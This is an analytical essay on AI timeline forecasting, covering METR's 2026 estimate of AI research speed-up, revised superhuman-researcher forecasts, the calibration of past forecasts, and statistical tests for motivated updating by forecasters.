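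Other forecasters had similar expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. There had been some evidence of a larger speed-up. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and in July Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

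The failure has several possible explanations. AI may help researchers more than the forecasters thought, or experiments and diminishing returns may limit progress less. METR's estimate may also be too high, or may include gains that did not come from AI. AI Futures Project tested changes to the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody substantially slowed development on purpose. In August, the earliest forecast in the group had been Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change.

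They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the rising uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
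| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress can accelerate without more compute | 2027 |
| Extension of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from running the model with its old settings and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's result. In Kokotajlo's version, that removes more than 96% of them. The remaining simulations combine unusual parameter values, so the date depends on how the forecasters set the extremes of their ranges, which they had little reason to examine closely. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied a slower rise than in most of the remaining simulations.

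The simpler methods don't have this problem, and most of them don't account for further acceleration. The extension of research taste, for example, gives 2027 even if progress continues at its recent pace. But several of these methods rely on Anthropic's data about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

### Could research compute explain the acceleration?

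METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. In late November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that Anthropic had probably increased this as well. He used a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples what researchers can do, they have three times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to triple its research compute. When both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI and gets 44%, or less than half, for AI's direct help.

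Anthropic had reason to do this, according to the argument, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did. To get more research compute, a company has to buy more chips or use fewer for training and customers, and either can become expensive. By Tadepalli's formula, AI's share falls below half only if research compute kept up with most of the rise in labour. If AI tripled researchers' output, research compute must have risen to at least 2.2 times its usual trend for this to happen.

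A large rise in research compute would help explain why the result looked so improbable. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grows at its usual rate, so labour has to rise ninefold to triple software progress. If compute and labour rose together, labour would only have to triple. The AI Futures Model also takes compute growth as given, so an unexpected shift of chips towards experiments could be mistaken for an unexpectedly large effect of AI.

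Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused the whole increase. The division matters for a forecast, though, because if AI directly caused 44% of the acceleration, its direct effect would be a speed-up of about 1.4x instead of 1.7x, and the rest would continue only while the company could keep adding chips. Tadepalli concluded that his result favours regulation that limits research compute.

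### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

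Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing newer models than those the October report covered.

DeepMind's report is compatible with METR's, because Anthropic could have sped up while Google did not. That would also be a third possible explanation for why METR's estimate fell to 1.4x when it included other developers. The November forecast requires only one company to reach the milestone, but the case for it is weaker if the acceleration depends on circumstances at Anthropic.

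In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to question the time-horizon measure itself. He compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes at these companies with METR-style estimates for models of the same ability. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

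A constant 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would delay a forecast by only about 20 months at Kokotajlo's four-month rate. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, since OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the gap keeps growing, faster progress on benchmarks would bring forward the automation of research by much less than the November forecast assumes. METR's assessment can't settle the question, because its figures also come from well-specified tasks.

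## How well calibrated have the forecasters been?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts. Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to the research speed-up that METR's 2026 findings implied, but events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen about one time in 25.

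The arrival of transformative AI would also be a single event, which can't establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Cotra's 2020 model gave it about an 8% chance of happening before 2030. If it happened in 2029, a forecaster who had given 50% would gain credibility, having rated it about six times as likely as Cotra did. But events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so her probabilities could still be well calibrated.

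Forecasts of many different quantities allow a better test. If a forecaster gives a probability distribution for each, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. If most outcomes land above the median, the forecaster tends to guess too low. If too many land at both extremes, the forecaster is overconfident. The test needs a fair number of questions, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals for five unrelated quantities has only a 33% chance that all five outcomes will fall inside them.

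The resolved forecasts cover either the inputs to a compute-centric forecast, such as spending and efficiency, or its outputs, which are AI capabilities. A forecaster can be good at predicting one and poor at predicting the other.

### Spending, compute prices and efficiency

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

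| Input | Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | Superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 (90% range) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | $35 million ($10–70 million) | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ from chip prices; 6 × 10¹⁷ in actual runs |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 (1.5–3.4) | 0.75 |

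The forecasters' clearest error was underestimating spending on training. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it probably did most of the training in 2024, at more than ten times the superforecasters' median cost estimate. The experts' median of $60 million was closer but still far too low. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta certainly trained by 2024, cost about $62 million at $2 a chip-hour, close to the top of the superforecasters' range.

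Part of this error came from misjudging how much had already been spent on training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, but OpenAI had not announced the model when the tournament closed. The forecasters saw that published training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, and many multiplied that figure by a modest amount. One team expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 close to the size of Chinchilla. The question also covered unreleased models, but Hadshar notes that the forecasters didn't mention in their written reasons that the largest run might be secret. Cotra had allowed for unpublished runs in 2020, guessing that the largest was two to eight times the size of AlphaStar.

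Her own forecast of $1 billion for the most expensive training run by the end of 2025 was too high if GPT-4.5 was still the most expensive at that point. But she had become less confident in that forecast in 2022, after technology shares fell.

The price forecasts are harder to score. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of FLOP per dollar, based on chip prices, is six times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and well outside their range. Some of the superforecasters had used old data and unknowingly predicted that compute would become more expensive than it already was. But developers don't get a chip's full theoretical output for its purchase price. DeepSeek got about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar when pretraining V3, at the rental price it assumed, and the figure for Llama 3.1 405B is the same. By that measure, the superforecasters were nearly right, and Cotra's original forecast was closer than the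 3.8 × 10¹⁸ she replaced it with in 2022. However, she thought large companies get a two- to threefold discount, which would put the true figure between her two forecasts.

For the efficiency question, forecasters predicted how much more efficient training an image classifier would be than it was for AlexNet, by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. The rate in the table comes from the difference between the two answers, so it can't be fully checked until 2030. OpenAI's public list of results was also rarely updated. The best available comparison is the 2022 finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years implies that efficiency grows 1.5x a year instead of 2.5x, which is too slow, though faster than Cotra assumed. One team calculated that the trend she relied on would produce a 382-fold gain by 2024, but others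 doubted that such a pace could last.

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into another compute-centric model, which Epoch AI released in 2023. This moved the median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065. The largest cause was the superforecasters' lower estimate of spending growth, which was 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%.

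Forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament erred in the other direction on compute. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell in the site's combined forecast. Overall, the outcomes were spread evenly enough to be consistent with no bias. But when he separated the questions by subject, he found opposite errors that had cancelled out: forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers.

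The forecasts were also overconfident when they were too high. In those cases, more outcomes fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many would have fallen between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

The compute result has little bearing on AI training, however. Some of the questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and several of the top machines had no graphics chips. So the result doesn't conflict with the evidence that the 2022 superforecasters greatly underestimated spending on training runs.

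### Benchmark scores

The tournament's benchmark forecasts were too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI performance.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
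| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions aren't independent, because one better generation of language models raises all four results at once. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 32,000, which overstates how surprising the results were. The results amount to something closer to one or two surprises than to four, which is still poor but much weaker evidence of bad calibration than four independent misses would be.

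The same people who made low forecasts about AI overestimated green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the low forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Other contests from the period had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI performance on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

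Forecasts for 2025 did better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, in which 421 people predicted results for the end of that year. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
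|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes. Some forecasters judged the tasks hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. After a late correction to the OSWorld result, that forecast was also too low, by 13 points.

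Four of the five results were above the median forecast. An unbiased forecaster would get a split at least that uneven three times in eight, so the count is no evidence that the group tended to forecast too low. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly due to timing. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score was already above the median of the forecasts submitted before the announcement, even before 2025 began.

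The group did worse on AI's effects outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, though even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three.

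They also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge calibration.

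### Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026

Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% reliability on METR's software tasks. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that she started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give just under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend was real.

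Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone hardly tested her forecast. METR had few tasks long enough to separate the best models. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In March, Cotra concluded that her forecast of 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

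In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that week is 40 hours, it equals the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her first forecast was then too low but within her stated range, and her corrected forecast was 2.5 times the actual figure.

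That verdict is provisional, because METR has added longer tasks and the horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the horizons depend on METR's estimates of human working time. A consistent error in those estimates could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range includes Cotra's January median and nearly reaches her March guess.

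Doubling times changed by less than 10% in the same tests, so they are a fairer basis for scoring forecasts. Going from 5 hours to 24 by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every six months, so Cotra's median growth rate was clearly too low.

There was also a reason to expect the opposite error. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Models could therefore lengthen their horizons from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement in ability. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth to longer tasks might have expected to guess too high.

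### The grading of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the AI 2027 scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, the quantities they measured had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The largest benchmark error was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run.

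Other grades depend on what counts as the prediction. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace in the graph that accompanied *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. AI's speed-up of research was far behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

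The method of averaging also affects the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before combining them, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice of the method with the lower result was reasonable, because making many similar predictions shouldn't raise a scenario's score.

They raised the grade to about 75% in July, and the group's August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that increase came from newer data. But the August grading also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the SWE-bench miss. Comparing the two grades therefore doesn't show how much progress accelerated between February and August.

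None of this tests calibration directly, because a scenario gives one path without probabilities. The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. Even if progress is slower than in the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time, 2028, could still be about right and Lifland's, 2031, too late.

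### Do the errors share a direction?

Cotra underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, and the tournament's superforecasters underestimated it by less two years later. Most benchmark forecasts from before 2023 were also too low. But *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and the 2025 survey overestimated some things and underestimated others. Moving all these forecasts a few years later, or a few years earlier, would have made some of them worse.

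The forecasters' assumptions about growth explain the errors somewhat better. The superforecasters expected rapid growth in spending to slow, but it continued. The *AI 2027* scenario projected that progress would accelerate early, but most quantities moved more slowly in 2025 than it projected. Extending the current trend would have avoided both mistakes. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than this kind of extrapolation, though many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Extrapolation can also fail when the trend changes. Cotra's forecast for 2026 stayed close to the long-run trend and predicted progress that was too slow, because the trend had become steeper.

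Any such pattern rests on a small sample. Each tournament has only dozens of scored questions, and a single advance, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can settle several of them in the same direction. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland also draw on the same METR measurements and read each other's work, so their forecasts aren't independent.

More short-range questions would help, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. But the results may not show whose predicted date for human-level machines to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected them later. A forecaster can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about how high a score a transformative system needs.

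## Can motivated updating be detected in the revisions?

Motivated updating means revising a forecast, or declining to revise it, to suit one's interests or earlier commitments rather than the evidence. Honest forecasters also make mistakes, so a poor track record doesn't establish it. An investigator would have to know how much the evidence should have changed the forecast, and people can honestly disagree about that. For example, when DeepSeek released V3, someone who thought in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B was about as efficient as a model could be had good reason to revise a lot, while someone who thought the leading American companies were already far more efficient than that had little reason to revise at all.

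Hindsight causes a similar problem. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress looks much too slow next to estimates that came out after her report, but she couldn't have used them. A fair critic has to judge her rate by the evidence available in 2020.

### When a forecast keeps moving the same way

A rational forecaster can't expect, on average, to move in a known direction. Anyone who gives an event 60% today and expects to give it 70% next month already has a reason to say 70%. Today's probability therefore has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later:

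p today = expected value of p later

A forecast that keeps moving the same way can still be rational, though many people conclude otherwise. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky complains of watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis points out that a rational forecaster's possible updates, weighted by their probability, must average zero, but their direction can be predictable. In January 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president, so they should have expected most news to favour him. Suppose good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%, but the forecast rises two times out of three.

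Forecasts of AI's arrival can drift for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which makes the expected wait ten years. If a year passes without AGI, the expected wait is still ten years, so the expected date moves a year later. This delay has a 90% chance of happening each year, and the 10% chance of a much earlier arrival balances it. An unbiased forecaster will therefore probably postpone the date year after year. Most published timelines are medians, and the median in this example drifts later even on average.

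A steady move towards earlier dates can also be rational. A comment on *You should expect to update in the direction of the truth* describes someone who thinks AI will either stall before AGI or reach it. That person should become more confident of AGI every year that AI doesn't stall.

Many forecasters revising in the same direction is also weak evidence of bias. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks people who had published at least two forecasts. Most moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and to later ones in 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. They may have been copying each other or responding to the same new models and METR measurements. The comparison is rough because it combines different definitions of AGI and sorts the forecasts into four periods.

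### Augenblick and Rabin's test

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to check a series of probabilities without knowing what the evidence warranted. They compare two quantities:

movement = sum of (next p − p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%, and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

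Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Before the tosses, the probability of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to zero or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed.

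The general proof takes one line. For a single revision,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − next p)

The right-hand side averages zero because the next probability averages p.

Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by some fixed year goes from 0.30 to 0.50, then to 0.35 and 0.60. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.125. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose slightly from 0.21 to 0.24, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.03 despite the considerable movement.

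That proves nothing, because the two quantities are equal only on average. Even in the coin example, no single series has a movement of 3/16. Augenblick and Rabin's formula puts the movement needed to reject rationality with 95% confidence at about 2.5 for a single series that starts at 0.30, which is 20 times the movement here. A forecast that swung back and forth by 20 percentage points would need more than 60 swings to reach that threshold.

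A refusal to update is even harder to detect. If a deadline approaches and the forecast event hasn't happened, a rational forecaster can go from 50% to near certainty that it won't, in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. So a single series with very little movement is always compatible with rational updating.

Excess movement across many series would show that people update badly, but not why. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Overreaction to news would produce this result. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial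 markets. An AI forecaster with the same habit would overreact to a minor benchmark result and underreact to a decisive one, whatever their interests.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting motivated updating, because it looks for a tendency to drift back towards 50%, whereas a motivated forecaster drifts towards a favoured answer. Augenblick and Rabin note that a variant measuring drift towards a particular belief would probably work better, but the investigator has to know which belief the person favours.

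### Applying the test to AI forecasts

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) calculates both quantities for Metaculus's combined forecasts, including those on 199 AI questions. In the second half of each question's life, the AI forecasts had an average movement of 0.0219 and an average fall in uncertainty of 0.0144, so they moved about 50% more than they should have.

Grilo could not reject rational updating, but he tested each question separately and averaged the p-values, which is a poor way to find a small bias that many questions share. He also included questions about dates and other quantities, treating the average forecast as if it were a probability. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a further problem with crowd forecasts. Old predictions stay in the average while new forecasters arrive, so the average can drift for days after attentive forecasters have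 settled on a number.

Most AI forecasters publish dates, which makes motivated updating very hard to detect. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster. Moving an expected date from 2030 to 2040 is a large change if the forecaster thought the possible dates spanned 15 years, but a small one if they thought the dates spanned centuries. Nobody can tell whether the move was too big without knowing the forecaster's full range.

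Cotra and Greenblatt have both given probabilities for a fixed deadline more than once, which allows a small trial:

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: transformative AI by 2036, from 15% to 35% | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Greenblatt: full automation of AI research by the start of 2029, from 25% to 15% | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Greenblatt: the same by the start of 2033, from 50% to 45% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

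The zero in the last row is uninformative because the formula gives zero for any revision that starts at 50%. The other two rows have opposite signs. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test on data with total movement below 3, and the total here is about 0.05. Reaching that minimum would take 75 revisions as large as Cotra's.

Frequent revision isn't suspicious in itself. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes a forecaster who starts at a 50% probability that AI destroys humanity and moves one percentage point at a time. Reaching certainty takes 2,500 steps on average, or nearly five a week if spread over ten years. Commenters objected that the evidence might arrive in a few large jumps, in which case a rational forecaster would revise much less often.

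### How interested parties read DeepSeek

Where statistics can't detect motivated updating, an investigator can compare people's conclusions about an event with their interests and earlier positions. DeepSeek's releases allow this comparison because people with opposing interests interpreted them within days of each other.

Amodei argued that V3 was on trend and that DeepSeek had made American controls on chip exports to China even more important. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Many investors sold, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

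| Who | Interest at stake | Earlier position | Evidence that should have changed the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Runs a competitor of DeepSeek; had campaigned for the controls | Had called for stronger controls a few weeks before | Smuggling of chips by the million |
| Critics of the controls | Vindication, for those already opposed; sales, for chip makers | The objection about lost sales didn't depend on DeepSeek | Signs that DeepSeek would have made the same savings with unlimited chips |
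| Investors who sold | Profit, which depends on being right | Had valued Nvidia more highly | Rising orders for chips |
| Nvidia | Chip sales, including to China | Had designed the H800 to comply with the rules | Proof that DeepSeek used smuggled chips |

The investors' reaction looks least like motivated updating. Nvidia shareholders had a financial interest in dismissing DeepSeek, yet many sold. Those who expected demand for chips to fall were wrong, since spending on AI compute kept rising, but their mistake went against their own interest. They sold about a month after DeepSeek published V3's cost, so they may have been reacting to R1 or to publicity. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store that week.

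Amodei and the critics disagreed about what had caused DeepSeek's efficiency. He credited its talented engineers and denied that the controls were the main reason for its innovations. Settling this would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. V3's largest saving came from mixture of experts, which researchers had developed years before the controls, but a shortage of chips may have given DeepSeek more reason to improve it.

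Amodei's case for export controls did not depend on whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend. If it was, nothing important had changed and the controls were still needed. If V3 had been far ahead, each chip would have been worth more to China, which on his argument is another reason to withhold chips. Reaching the same conclusion whatever the result can be a sign of motivated reasoning. But his argument rested mainly on whether China could obtain millions of chips, and there he made two claims that evidence could have counted against. He thought a company could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also took DeepSeek's mixed stock of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise it would have owned only the best ones.

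Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend has a different weakness, because he stated the trend afterwards. Epoch AI had published its estimate, 3x a year, nine months before V3, while Amodei offered his guess of 4x only after R1. Someone who picks the trend after seeing the result can make almost anything look expected. Choosing 4x over 3x made little difference here, since 3x would lower the saving he should have expected from V3 by at most about a quarter. But the 1.68x from his own team's 2020 paper would have made V3 look ahead of the trend. He had reasons to reject that figure, though they don't support 4x in particular.

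Bias could also affect what Amodei left out. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay posted to the forum LessWrong, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and Amodei didn't mention it. Leaving it out would suit someone who wants DeepSeek to look unremarkable, but it would also be natural if the leading companies already knew that the method worked, which outsiders couldn't check.

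### Did social pressure set the answer in Biological Anchors?

A commenter on Alexander's 2026 post-mortem suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, so that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the kind of motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deceit. Yudkowsky makes a harsher charge, arguing that people around Open Philanthropy favoured beliefs that sounded moderate, and that AGI in 2050 sounded moderate.

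The commenter's main evidence was Cotra's revision to 2040. Opinion in the field was moving towards earlier dates and she moved with it, though she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. But she published the revision before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the commenter conceded that the big shift in opinion came only after the release. Conversation can change a forecast through good arguments or through pressure to conform, and the revised date looks the same in both cases.

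Alexander replied that examining the report more closely had made him doubt the hypothesis. He thought Cotra had little freedom to choose another rate, because she used the only existing study of algorithmic progress. But her evidence allowed a wide range of rates, and she chose from the slow end. The rest of the model gave her even more freedom, since Kokotajlo's inputs produced a median of about 2030 and the tournament forecasters' inputs produced one of about 2090. Cotra could therefore have steered the result towards a date that sounded reasonable, but this doesn't show that she did.

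A critic who already knows a forecast can also always find a motive that fits its date. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters are often accused either of pushing AGI back to a time when nobody can check the forecast or of pulling it forward so that they can hope to live forever.

Hindsight makes the charge sound stronger than it is. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's remarks, one reader argued that calling a mistake "blindingly obvious" after learning the answer adds no evidence, and that only predictions made in advance should count. Another answered that hindsight can expose bad reasoning as well as bad luck, just as a counterexample can help mathematicians find a flaw in a proof they had accepted. Yudkowsky did criticise Cotra's method in advance and deserves credit for that, but even an obvious flaw in someone's reasoning doesn't show what caused it.

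When opinion moves towards an early critic, this is weaker evidence for the critic's view than it seems. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and a forecaster who gives every one of them 99%. Nine times out of ten, the consensus will move towards that forecaster as the evidence comes in. The forecaster will look ahead of the crowd but score worse overall, because the one miss lowers the score by more than the nine small gains raise it.

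Better evidence might come from saved versions of Cotra's spreadsheet, which could show that she changed her inputs whenever they produced an early date but not when they produced a late one. An auditor could also list every judgement in the report and count how many pushed the date each way. Among those she disclosed, assuming slower algorithmic progress than her main source had measured made the date later, and allowing for unpublished training runs larger than AlphaStar made it earlier. Without a full count or a record of her drafts, the social-pressure hypothesis remains a suspicion.

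### Safeguards that forecasters have used

Forecasters can make motivated updating harder even if nobody can test for it. For their August 2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried to choose the model's parameters without looking at the resulting dates. The one exception they disclosed was that Lifland had seen the results of the simple coding-uplift calculation before setting his own uplift parameters. They also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

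This safeguard works only if forecasters can't guess the result. The uplift calculation has three inputs, and anyone familiar with it knows that a shorter doubling time gives an earlier date. Kokotajlo wrote that he had not done the arithmetic in his head. The full model's output is harder to predict, but its developers have worked with it long enough to know whether raising most of the parameters makes the forecast date earlier or later.

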